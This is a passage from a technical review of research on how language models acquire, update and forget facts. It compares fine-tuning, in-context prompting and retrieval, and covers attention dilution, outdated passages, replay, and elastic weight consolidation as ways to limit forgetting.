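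### New words in unrelated answers

A single surprising text can also affect unrelated answers. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* tested this with 1,320 short texts, each built around one of 12 keywords. Each run trained a model on one of these texts by including it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches, alongside seven ordinary texts. After learning a text that claimed people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

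They measured this spillover with the ratio

S = average of (keyword's probability after training / its probability before)

over prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of the sand typically is". The best predictor was how surprising the keyword was in its own text. If the model had given it a probability above about one in a thousand before training, there was little spillover, and below that level there was usually much more. The pattern appeared after only three exposures, spaced 20 batches apart. Prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs, showed a much weaker effect.

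A ratio can be large without changing the model's answers. If a word's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the ratio is 100, but the model will still almost never use the word. In the vermilion example, though, the model did produce the word.

Surprise seems to cause the spillover as well as predict it. The researchers rewrote 48 of the worst texts, adding intermediate explanations that made the keyword less surprising. This cut the median spillover score by 75% in Google's PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama models. The models still learned the original texts.

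Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes worked even better in PaLM 2, reducing spillover by 96% while leaving memory of the text largely intact. This resembles Palit and colleagues' result that removing the largest piece of each weight change brought back many old answers. The researchers who measured spillover could not explain why surprising words spread. Spillover increased with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2, but not in Gemma or Llama.

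### Replacing an answer the model already has

When a fact changes, a model needs to give the new answer, stop giving the old one and leave other facts alone. Wu and colleagues tested the first two requirements by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on altered facts and asking about each in ten wordings. Of the facts the model had known, it then gave only the new answer for 29%, both the old and the new answer across the ten wordings for 37%, only the old answer for 12%, and neither for 21%. A test with a single wording could count a fact as replaced when another wording would still produce the old answer.

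Other studies find outdated answers less often, but they still find some. In *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), a 4-billion-weight Qwen model given a single LoRA update returned the outdated answer to 9.8% of reworded questions on one set of facts and 6.8% on another. After a sequence of updates, the rate was 17.1%, which the paper's own training method reduced to 7.7%. Replacing facts can also take a lot of training. *KARLA* (2026) reports that models needed hundreds of LoRA steps to absorb revised facts, although larger models needed fewer.

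Self-distillation may be less suited to replacing a fact than to adding one, because the teacher still believes the old answer. Suppose λ is 1 and we ignore the rescaling. The student's loss is then lowest when its probabilities are the average of the teacher's and the training answer:

p(answer) = ½ · [1 if it is the training answer, otherwise 0] + ½ · p_teacher(answer)

If the teacher spreads its probability for an unfamiliar place evenly over 20 countries, the student gives the right country 52.5% and each of the others 2.5%. But if the teacher gives an outdated answer 90% and the new one almost nothing, the student gives the new answer about 50% and the old one 45%. A small disturbance could then bring the old answer back. Kaplan and colleagues did not test facts that had changed.

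#### Damage to neighbouring facts

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how replacing one fact affects others. They built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia, in which two facts are neighbours if they share a person, place or thing. They then used LoRA to train four models, with 2 to 31 billion weights, to replace facts with false claims, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. For each replacement, they trained the model on 150 question-and-answer pairs that expressed the false claim and 500 on other subjects, to protect the rest of its knowledge.

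They then asked about facts up to five links away that the model had answered correctly before. About 36% of the answers became wrong, across about 139,000 comparisons. In all four models, an answer was more likely to change if many other facts shared it. This is consistent with the greater loss of maybe-known facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, because a model can be unsure of a fact even when many other facts share its answer.

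Similar spelling explained little of the damage. When two names were nearly identical, 64% of the answers became wrong, but these made up less than 1% of all pairs. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the overlap that mattered was between hidden states, which can be similar even when the names look quite different. Zhang and colleagues did not measure that overlap in this comparison, so interference could still explain the damage. Some changes may also have been appropriate, since a model that accepts Lyon as the capital of France should change certain other answers about the country.

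### Ten weeks of changes to Wikipedia

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with facts that had changed in the real world. The researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from 20 November 2025 and the first days of December, January and February, and took 500 changed facts from each of the three intervals for training. After each round of training, they tested Qwen3-8B on 50 changed facts and on 50 facts that had stayed the same throughout and never appeared in the training questions.

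The study compared eight methods. GEPA and ACE leave the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score well, while ACE maintains a list of notes in the prompt. Four others train the weights: ordinary supervised fine-tuning; SDFT, a form of self-distillation; and GRPO and SDPO, which learn from scored answers. Cartridges trains a compressed memory that the model reads before the prompt, and In-place TTT makes temporary weight changes for each input.

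GEPA did best on the changed facts, scoring 18% after the first round and 24% after the third, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 32% to 26%. ACE showed a milder version of the same trade-off. GEPA's search selected instructions for producing the changed facts and did not test the unchanged ones. Supplying facts through an automatically rewritten prompt can therefore also make a model lose some of its stable knowledge, although deleting the prompt would restore that knowledge.

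Among the methods that train weights, GRPO did best. On the changed facts, it averaged 1.6 points above the original model, with a gain of 6.2 points in the second round, and this did not come with losses on the unchanged facts. SDFT did poorly on the changed facts, and its score on the unchanged ones fell from about 30% to 15%. SDPO had similar problems. Cartridges and In-place TTT did little harm to unchanged facts but taught the model almost nothing.

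Most of these differences are small. With 50 questions, each is worth 2 points, so GEPA's loss on unchanged facts is three questions and GRPO's average gain is less than one. A score of 30% has a standard error of up to 6.5 points.

#### Catastrophic memorizing

The researchers call the failure to give up outdated facts "catastrophic memorizing", the opposite of catastrophic forgetting. Their scores don't measure this failure directly, because they only show whether the model gave the new answer. A wrong reply could be the outdated answer or something else.

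The weight-training methods also had little chance to replace old facts. Each round was a single pass through 500 examples in about 16 updates, far fewer than the hundreds that *KARLA* reports. The paper also lists the 500 training facts and the 50 test facts separately. If the two sets don't overlap, training on the questions and answers never included the new facts in the test, so the model's low score can't show that old facts persisted despite training on their replacements.

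The scoring may have exaggerated the damage to unchanged facts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference, F₁, was at least 0.5:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. Suppose the reference is "Buenos Aires" and the model writes "It is twinned with the city of Buenos Aires". The scorer drops "the", and two of the remaining eight words match, so P is 0.25, R is 1 and F₁ is 0.4. This answer is correct but counts as a miss, so training that makes a model wordier can look like forgetting.

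In an appendix, the researchers repeated the experiment with cleaner data and gave partial credit for partly matching answers. They removed edits that only changed formatting or wording, and used a language model to check that each remaining edit reflected a real change. Most of the damage to unchanged facts then disappeared, including SDFT's large loss. Ordinary fine-tuning and SDFT neither learned the changed facts nor harmed the others. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, up from the original model's 0.17, and did little or no harm to the unchanged ones. These results come from one run, and the data and scoring changed together, so it is unclear whether the original data or the original scoring had produced the apparent damage.

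## Why a fact in the prompt avoids these failures, and where the prompt fails

Facts in the prompt aren't stored in the weights, so learning other facts can't overwrite them. Models can also usually reverse and combine facts given in the prompt. But the prompt may not contain the right text, or the model may fail to use it.

### How attention reads a fact

An attention layer turns the hidden state at every position in the text into two vectors, a key and a value. At the position where the model is about to answer, it also calculates a query, q. The score of each position i measures how well its key matches the query, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

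sᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here d is the number of dimensions in each key. The output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight aᵢ.

Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "Ilse Torvane comes from Tromsø" and ends with a question about her hometown. By the time the model processes "Tromsø", lower layers can have added Torvane's name to the hidden state at that position. The key at that position can then match a question about Torvane, and the value can make "Tromsø" the likely answer. A query about Tromsø can also match that position and retrieve the name, which lets the model answer the reversed question. Attention layers at every depth can read the sentence, whereas a fact recalled from the weights can become available too late for the remaining layers to use it. This may be why chaining two facts is easier when they are in the prompt.

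Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, show that a trained weight matrix is also a kind of key-value memory. Adding up the effect of every update on a key k, as in the example of Torvane and Moura, gives

Wk = W₀k − η Σᵢ (kᵢ · k) δᵢ

Here W₀ is the starting matrix, and kᵢ and δᵢ are the key and error of training example i. The sum includes every example, so in this sense, as Gershman and colleagues point out, the layer never forgets an example, though it may become unable to retrieve it. But the matrix holds only the total, so removing one example requires knowing its key and error, whereas removing a fact from a prompt only requires deleting the sentence.

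The model stores each key and value from the prompt separately. In an ordinary language model, the computation at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so adding a passage at the end does not change the earlier keys and values. Adding a passage at the beginning can change the hidden states of later passages, but it does not change the weights.

### Dilution

New passages do compete for attention. If the relevant item scores 8 and a single competitor scores 2, the relevant item's weight is

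e⁸ / (e⁸ + e²) ≈ 99.8%

With a thousand competitors that each score 2, it is

e⁸ / (e⁸ + 1,000 × e²) ≈ 29%

The exponentials keep the relevant item's share of attention from falling further. If attention weighted items in direct proportion to their scores, that share would be 8/2,008, or 0.4%. Researchers call the loss of weight to competing items "dilution." It leaves the relevant key and value intact, so removing the competitors restores the weight at once.

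Competitors' scores matter far more than their number. One competitor that also scores 8 takes half the weight, as would about 400 competitors scoring 2. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) estimates that a passage closely resembling the relevant one can compete about 340 times as strongly as an unrelated passage. If such passages make up 10% of the distracting text, they account for about 97% of the competition.

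In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a model with 0.6 billion weights. They put documents in its context and trained it to name the one that answered a query. The model encoded each document separately, so adding documents could not change the keys and values of the others.

The model named the right document 95.8% of the time when given 500 documents from a set of web search queries, but only 0.2% of the time when given 10,000. In the layer where the model's answer begins to form, the relevant document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The output as a whole shrank by only about a third, as text from other documents took the relevant document's place.

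The researchers then limited the later layers to the 256 documents with the highest attention scores. With 10,000 documents, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 18.8% on the web queries and from 0.5% to 78.5% on questions that combine facts from Wikipedia. A conventional search program built from the same model scored 20.2% and 79.5%. Removing the other documents therefore undid most of the damage specific to attention. The remaining errors on the web queries mostly reflect a hard test, because the researchers had filled the collection with documents that closely resembled the right ones.

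They also tried sharpening the softmax. If the relevant document scores Δ above each of N competitors, its weight is about 1/(1 + N·e^(−Δ)), which shrinks towards zero as N grows. Multiplying every score by s·log N, where s is a constant, changes this to

a ≈ 1 / (1 + N^(1 − sΔ))

which stays high for any N as long as sΔ is greater than 1. This raised accuracy on the Wikipedia questions to 56.8%. On the web queries, the relevant document still received only 1.9% of the attention in that layer, up from 0.18%, presumably because many competitors scored nearly as high.

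The small model had trained with only 256 documents at a time, which probably made its collapse worse. The score of Google's Gemini-3-flash on the web queries also fell, from 95.0% to 16.2%, but the search program's score fell almost as much, so dilution is not necessarily the main cause there.

### The same invented facts by both routes

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning with supplying facts in the prompt, without using a search program to choose the passages. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on sets of invented facts and gave the original model the same sets in one long prompt. For each question, they compared the probabilities each model gave to several possible answers, without listing the options in the prompt.

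One dataset described celebrities invented by Berglund and colleagues. When the model had to name the person from the description, it was almost always right with all the training text in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than the 25% expected from guessing among the four names because it had also acquired a bias. It always chose names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the description.

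Two other sets used nonsense words. One contained 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to choose "less" or "more" to complete the reversed sentence. The prompt again did better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. The other set contained 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", and the model had to pick the right conclusion from six statements. Fine-tuning did somewhat better than guessing, perhaps because words that appear together become associated, but the prompt did much better.

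The largest set described 110 kinds of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. The relations between them came from the real world, but nonsense words replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives. For example, the articles might include the equivalents of "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", and the model would have to say whether dogs are warm-blooded. Putting the articles in the prompt worked moderately better than fine-tuning on them, both for reversals and for conclusions from two facts. Fine-tuning alone did better than guessing on these reversals, because other facts in the articles indirectly supported the right answer.

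The prompt's advantage nearly disappeared on held-out categories. For these, the articles stated only the larger category that each thing belonged to. The model had to infer everything else, which was hard whether it had the articles in the prompt or had learned them through weight updates.

Lampinen and colleagues then used the prompt to improve the training data. They had a language model rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the whole training set and had it write out, for each document, what followed from that document combined with the rest. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences worked as well as putting the text in the prompt on the celebrity test, and better on many of the other tests. EntiGraph rewrites text in much the same way.

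Splitting the expanded documents into single sentences made this training more effective. When a document states a fact twice, the model can use the first statement to predict the second, so it learns little from the second. It can't do this when it is trained on each sentence separately.

The comparison was somewhat uneven because, for the largest sets, the prompt contained only a random eighth of the documents. The researchers had found that longer prompts caused interference. Many facts appeared in several documents, but the prompt may still have lacked some that the fine-tuned model had seen. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the prompt much less effective, so the nonsense tests may understate its advantage with ordinary facts. A smaller Gemini model, with 8 billion weights, did worse with the prompt than with plain fine-tuning on some tests, including the two-fact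 conclusions. The prompt's advantage therefore depends on how well the model uses long prompts.

### A fast memory beside a slow one

The theory of complementary learning systems offers one possible explanation for why a model uses a sentence flexibly when it is in the prompt but rigidly when it was learned through weight updates. James McClelland and colleagues put the theory forward in 1995 to explain why the brain seems to have two kinds of memory. The hippocampus quickly records individual episodes, while the neocortex learns slowly from many interleaved experiences and extracts what they have in common. A fast, separate store lets a person remember something new without disturbing older knowledge, and replaying the episodes later can gradually transfer them to the slow system.

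In this analogy, the weights are the slow system, and a document store that feeds the prompt is the fast one. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that the fast store also lets a learner use an experience later for a purpose that was irrelevant at the time. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze, but went straight to the food or water later when they needed it.

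They see the reversal curse as one example of a broader limitation, which is that training prepares a language model for the predictions a text calls for, but not for questions whose answers the text only implies. A model that learned "Plato taught Aristotle" in training can answer "Who taught Aristotle?" when that sentence is in its prompt, but usually not otherwise.

The researchers tested this by training small transformers from scratch. In one experiment, the model learned 20,000 facts about invented things and the reversed forms of 19,800 of them, but it got almost none of the other 200 reversals right. In another experiment, it learned thousands of codes that each replaced 40 symbols with others. It could recite a code and apply one that was in its context. But from memory, it could not encode symbols it had seen only in the code's definition and never in an encoding exercise.

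Both problems largely disappeared when the researchers put the relevant training document back in the context alongside some irrelevant ones. Irrelevant documents alone did not help much. The benefit was smaller when the model had to navigate a maze to an object it had passed but never had as a goal.

Retrieval worked well only if training had also included documents in which one part helped to predict another, such as a fact followed by its reversal. Without them, models with retrieval got only about 12% of the reversals and 6% of the encoding tests right. This suggests that the weights need to hold only the general skill of using a nearby passage, while the fact itself can stay in the text. Gradient descent can learn that skill well because it helps with many documents. Using a fact in the prompt therefore still depends on the weights, and the Baseten models became worse at it after many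 rounds of training.

These experiments support the analogy as a way to design AI systems, but they can't show that the brain works like this. As Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge, they also leave out the hardest part for a real system, finding the relevant document, because the researchers chose it themselves.

### A contrary result with artificial grammars

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found no such advantage for the prompt. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, strings of symbols generated by an artificial grammar, either as training data or in the prompt. They then tested whether each model gave higher probabilities to new grammatical strings than to strings with one error.

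The score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical string gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen faulty one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With enough examples, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. Prompting was usually worse and varied much more between models. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, model family averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.78.

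The researchers also changed between one and five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on the new grammars. The two routes did about equally well on these, and both worked only for the grammar closest to the original.

This contradicts the results on reversals less directly than it seems to. "Plato taught Aristotle" implies who taught Aristotle, so a model with that sentence in its prompt has the information it needs to answer. Strings from one grammar don't imply the rules of another, so seeing the original strings again would not supply the changed rules. A model could extend what it had learned only as far as the grammars were alike. Learning a grammar also means finding a pattern shared by many examples, which is what slow learning should do best.

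The result does show that prompting does not always generalise better when a test differs from the training data. Fine-tuning generalised better than prompting on a set of ordinary-language questions about whether one sentence implies another. Prompting also worked worst with symbols that rarely appeared in pretraining, much as it did with nonsense names in Gemini.

### When the search misses the passage

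A search can miss a fact that is in the store, as happened with most of Thede and colleagues' two-part questions. *MemFail* (2026) gives an example from a system that stores facts about people. The original fact was that Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown, but the search returned a vaguer note about "certain visits to places". When asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the model answered "maybe" instead of "no".

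Large collections make this worse, even for programs trained for search. In Gollapudi and colleagues' experiment, the conventional program ranked the right document first for 95.5% of the web queries with 500 documents, but for only 20.2% with 10,000. On LIMIT, a set of questions designed to be hard for programs that represent each document as one vector, the figure was 2.9% with 10,000 short biographies. A real system usually passes several documents to the language model, so it would miss the right one less often than these figures suggest.

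Better search can't solve every case. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) sorted 847 failures of a system that searches while it reasons. In 43%, the collection did not contain the information. Another 26% came from badly worded queries, such as those where "Washington" could mean a person or a state. In the other 31%, the system searched at a bad moment and interrupted a useful line of reasoning.

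A model can fail even with the right passage in its prompt. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) compares two systems on 1,000 questions that each require several facts. The system that found more of the evidence made more reasoning errors, which accounted for 25.9% of its failures, compared with 9.4% for the other system. Presumably, some questions that the other system failed for lack of evidence now failed at the reasoning step, though finding evidence was still the main problem for questions that needed the longest chains of facts. Small models may also not use the passage. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a 7-billion-weight model sometimes failed with the right passage in its prompt, and in 61% of those failures its reply had no meaningful overlap with the passage.

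### When other text interferes

Models tend to do worse as prompts get longer, which researchers call context rot. Length and content usually grow together, so Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, varied them separately. Five models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among other text.

Neutral filler, such as random words, barely reduced accuracy. One 1.5-billion-weight model stayed at least 96% accurate with up to 32,000 tokens of filler. When sentences about other secret codes filled the same space, accuracy fell to 11–21% in prompts of 8,000 tokens or more. In shorter prompts, the share of attention left on the right sentence explained 35–58% of the variation in the models' losses, while the logarithm of the length explained 2–8%. This is a correlation, since Liu did not change the attention directly.

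Sentences that gave the river a different code caused most of the damage. Without them, accuracy was at least 97% in prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. When a prompt contained two codes for the river, no model could have answered reliably, because there was no reason to choose one over the other. A model that divided its probability equally between them would add log 2, or 0.69, to its loss. The 1.5-billion-weight model did worse than this, adding 1.37 with one rival code. Still, the experiment is better evidence that contradictions are harmful than that models overlook clear facts.

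Length can still reduce accuracy in other tasks. When Liu padded general-knowledge questions with about 4,000 tokens of blank space, the same model's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 36.0%. Position matters too. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes a well-documented tendency for models to attend more to the beginning and end of a prompt than to the middle, regardless of relevance.

### When the prompt contradicts the weights

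If training taught a model that Torvane comes from Bergen, a passage that places her in Tromsø has to override that answer. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time when a passage contradicted it, but Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models followed the passage about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes much of the difference to the passages. The 2021 study swapped one name for another, leaving text that no longer quite made sense, while the 2024 study used fluent passages written to contradict the trained answer.

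He then gave newer models false statements, such as the wrong director for a film. The table shows how often two of these models adopted the false answer.

| Situation | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| False statement, then the question | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| False statement after the model had already answered | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| The same, for well-known subjects only | 71.0% | 71.7% |
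| Instruction to use only the document | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to use its own knowledge | 6.1% | 7.6% |

Without the false statement, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%, so they often didn't know the right answer to begin with. But when the prompt reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer and then contradicted it, the model adopted the false statement about 98% of the time, whether its earlier answer was right or wrong. The instructions made the largest difference, so whoever writes the prompt partly controls how often a model follows a passage.

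Other models give the answer they learned in training more often. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, partly because some smaller ones had never learned it. The wording of the question could matter more than the model. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a plain question with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. A rate measured with one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave with another.

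*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that passages are least persuasive about facts that change over time or are in dispute. This is a problem for retrieval, because changing facts are a main reason to use it.

#### Outdated passages

Following the prompt is a problem when the prompt is out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (*Stale-Document Poisoning*, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed in medicine, law, software or the policies of online platforms. The models they tested followed an up-to-date passage 97–100% of the time. But a single outdated passage led a Llama model to abandon 30% of the answers it had given correctly without the passage, and a Qwen model to abandon 37%. Telling the models to follow the document raised these figures to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct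 medical answers.

Giving the date of the question helped only a little. But the 72-billion-weight Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases tested once the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying. The model could use this information but did not reliably work it out from dates.

Document stores make such conflicts likely, because adding a new fact doesn't delete the old one. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026) tested a coding assistant's memory on facts that had changed in real software projects. With ordinary retrieval, the assistant gave the outdated value 36% of the time when it had to answer. Using a language model to re-rank the search results did not help. Removing each old value from the store when a new one arrived reduced the error almost to zero. This requires some way to recognise that two entries concern the same fact, but it is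 still simpler than deleting a fact from a model's weights.

### When the text is gone

Supplying Torvane's hometown in a thousand prompts doesn't make a model any more likely to give it correctly when the next prompt leaves it out. The system has to find the passage and process it again each time. Saving the passage's keys and values avoids some of the repeated work, but Gollapudi and colleagues estimate that this takes about a thousand times as much memory as an ordinary search index of the same documents.

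Conclusions the model draws in one conversation are also missing from the next. If it infers from two passages that Torvane comes from north of the Arctic Circle, the next conversation starts without that conclusion. A system can save the conclusion in its document store, but it then has to find that note among all the others and correct it if either passage changes. Training the model on the conclusion would make it available without a search, but the conclusion would again share weights with everything else the model has learned.

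## Training methods that protect facts already learned

Researchers have tried to limit the loss of old facts when a model learns new ones. Some methods keep the important weights near their old values, some keep the model's predictions steady, and others leave most of the weights unchanged. Only one of the studies below compares its method with retrieval.

### Penalties for changing important weights

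Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, slows changes to the weights that mattered most in earlier training. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced it, drawing on evidence that the mammalian brain protects older knowledge in a similar way. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) gives the loss for learning new material B after old material A as

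L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on the new material, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after training on A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the model's outputs on the old material. If a small change in a weight would alter those outputs a lot, Fᵢ is large and the penalty holds the weight close to its old value.

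In a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) tested EWC on small image tasks, using handwritten digits that were rotated or had their pixels rearranged. EWC significantly reduced forgetting and only slightly slowed learning of the new tasks.

Facts seem to be harder to protect. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) argues that EWC makes a model forget facts more slowly but doesn't change the end result of training. The researchers analyse a one-layer transformer with a single attention head and no separate feed-forward layer. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and a one-token answer, and the attention weights change so slowly that the researchers treat them as fixed. The model's knowledge is then a table of scores y for how strongly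 each token, such as "Torvane", supports each answer, such as "Tromsø".

In ordinary training, these scores approach values that depend only on which tokens and answers occur together in the current data. If the data cover only new people, the model eventually loses what it knew about the old ones, whatever its starting point. EWC pulls each score towards its old value with strength kw, where k is the penalty's overall strength and w is the score's importance. Wang and colleagues argue that this can preserve what the model knows about a token only if all of the token's scores are important, which they don't expect when a model stores many facts.

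Their conclusion is too strong as a general statement about penalties. Suppose the new data pull a score towards y_new with strength a. With the penalty, it settles at

y = (a·y_new + kw·y_old) / (a + kw)

This differs from y_new unless kw is very small compared with a. The argument therefore depends on EWC giving almost no importance to many scores that the old facts rely on.

Their experiments do show EWC failing in practice. They trained Pythia-160M (160 million weights) on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on 20,000 new people. Afterward, the model gave the right first token for 9.1% of the old facts without EWC and for 8.7–9.1% with three strengths of EWC. EWC also made the model worse at learning new facts, as it reproduced 68.5% of the new answers in full without EWC but only 10–40% with it. In Qwen2.5-0.5B (half a billion weights), EWC lowered accuracy on the old facts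 as well.

Wang and colleagues stopped these runs once the model reached a target accuracy on the first tokens of the new answers, so the results can't show where training would have ended. Kaplan and colleagues had a little more success with a similar penalty. Wang and colleagues did not compare any of their methods with retrieval.

### Replaying old material

In the one-layer analysis, replay changes the end point directly, because the old facts are part of the loss again. If α is the share of new text, the answers that a token comes to support follow the distribution

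P = (1 − α) · P_old + α · P_new

where P_old and P_new are the distributions of answers that occur with the token in the old and new text. Suppose "Ilse" occurs with three old people, from Tromsø, Bergen and Oslo, and two new ones, from Recife and Natal. With 80% new text, "Ilse" supports each Norwegian town at 6.7% and each Brazilian town at 40%, and the surname has to narrow the choice. With no old text, the Norwegian towns get nothing.

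When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a mixture with 10% real old text, including one biography of each person in the old data, the model gave the right first token for 94.2% of the old facts, compared with 25.2% without replay. When the old text instead covered half of the people twice and omitted the rest, accuracy was 82.8%. If accuracy stayed near 94% for the people in the replayed text, it must have been about 71% for the others, so replay seems to protect many facts that it doesn't repeat.

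#### Replay text from the model itself

Developers often lack a model's original training data, but they can use a copy of the model to write replacement text before the new training starts. The results depend on the prompt. An older method, LAMOL, starts each text with a special token. Wang and colleagues propose STOC, which runs each new document through the model, selects the short snippets that receive the most attention, and has the original model continue from them. Their theory predicts that attention favours the tokens that narrow down the answer most. Continuations from those tokens should bring out old facts that share wording with the new ones. The table shows first-token accuracy for Pythia-160M.

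| How the replay text starts | Old facts, 50% new text | New facts, 50% new text | Old facts, 90% new text | New facts, 90% new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random snippets | 19.0% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 93.9% |
| LAMOL | 21.0% | 94.2% | 12.9% | 94.1% |
| STOC | 55.9% | 93.7% | 22.0% | 94.2% |
| STOC, lower six layers frozen | 59.1% | 93.9% | 44.8% | 94.4% |

STOC's large advantage did not carry over to Qwen2.5-0.5B, where STOC led LAMOL by 1 to 2.5 points and both kept 63–69% of the old facts. On three sets of real-world facts, STOC kept only 2 to 3 points more of Qwen's old knowledge than training without replay did. Some of the replay text was nonsense, including a question about an invented species of Philippine mountain goat.

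Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, came much closer to eliminating forgetting, although they mostly measured general ability instead of particular facts. They add a penalty on the model's predictions for the replay text:

L = L_new + λ · KL(original model ‖ current model)

Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation uses the same kind of KL penalty, but on the training texts instead of replay text. When the original model wrote the replay text, a KL penalty on that text has the same average gradient as ordinary next-token training on it. But the penalty gives a steadier signal because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, instead of rewarding only the sampled one.

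They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an instruction-following model with about a billion weights. Given only the token that marks the beginning of a text, it still wrote documents like those used in pretraining, such as a research abstract, an essay on Cinderella and Python code. They then trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Ordinary training lowered its accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge, and the KL penalty prevented almost all of this loss.

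The penalty worked equally well with text from the pretraining data of OLMo 3, a different model. Ordinary next-word training on that text caused more forgetting than using no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that ordinary training forces the model to learn a new kind of text, while the penalty only trains it to keep making the same predictions. If so, replay text may be useful even when it is false. However, a model may rarely or never write about an obscure person when it generates text freely, and averages over general tests can't show whether it has kept facts about such people. The study did not include retrieval.

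#### Why the two kinds of penalty differ

EWC penalises changes to weights, while the KL method penalises changes to predictions on old or similar text. Wang and colleagues' finding that penalties fail therefore does not necessarily contradict Marek and colleagues' finding that a penalty works. In the terms of the one-layer analysis, the KL method is a form of replay.

EWC can be seen as a rough approximation of the KL penalty. For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL divergence on the old material is approximately

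½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F is the full Fisher matrix, which includes interactions between weights. EWC uses only the diagonal of this matrix, so it treats each weight separately. Suppose an output is the sum of two weights. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising both by 1 changes it by 2. EWC penalises both changes equally. This is a serious weakness when many facts depend on combinations of the same weights. The approximation also becomes less accurate as the weights move further from their old values.

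### Spare capacity and learning rate

Even with replay, a model can run out of capacity for new information. Marek and colleagues pretrained two copies of a 6-million-weight model on English and Spanish, then trained them further on Spanish. The first had been pretrained on 20 tokens per weight, and the KL penalty let it improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second had been pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight and had little capacity left, so every improvement in Spanish made its English worse. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models could not reach the target for Spanish. Among models that had reached the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less.

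This matters because developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run. But the number of new facts is rarely large compared with a big model's capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates of 2 to 4 bits per weight. At 2 bits, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 16 billion bits. Recording which of 1,000 equally likely towns a person comes from takes about 10 bits, so a million hometowns take 10 million bits, or 0.06% of the total. The same hometowns would fill most of the 6-million-weight model. Storing them actually takes more bits than this, because the model also has to recognise the names.

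Marek and colleagues also found that lower learning rates reduced forgetting but required more steps to learn the same material. Below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. Replay let them use a high rate and finish sooner without the forgetting it normally causes. A high learning rate during pretraining also reduced later forgetting. Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million weights and only one new task, so the size of the effects may differ in larger models.

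### The dispute over LoRA

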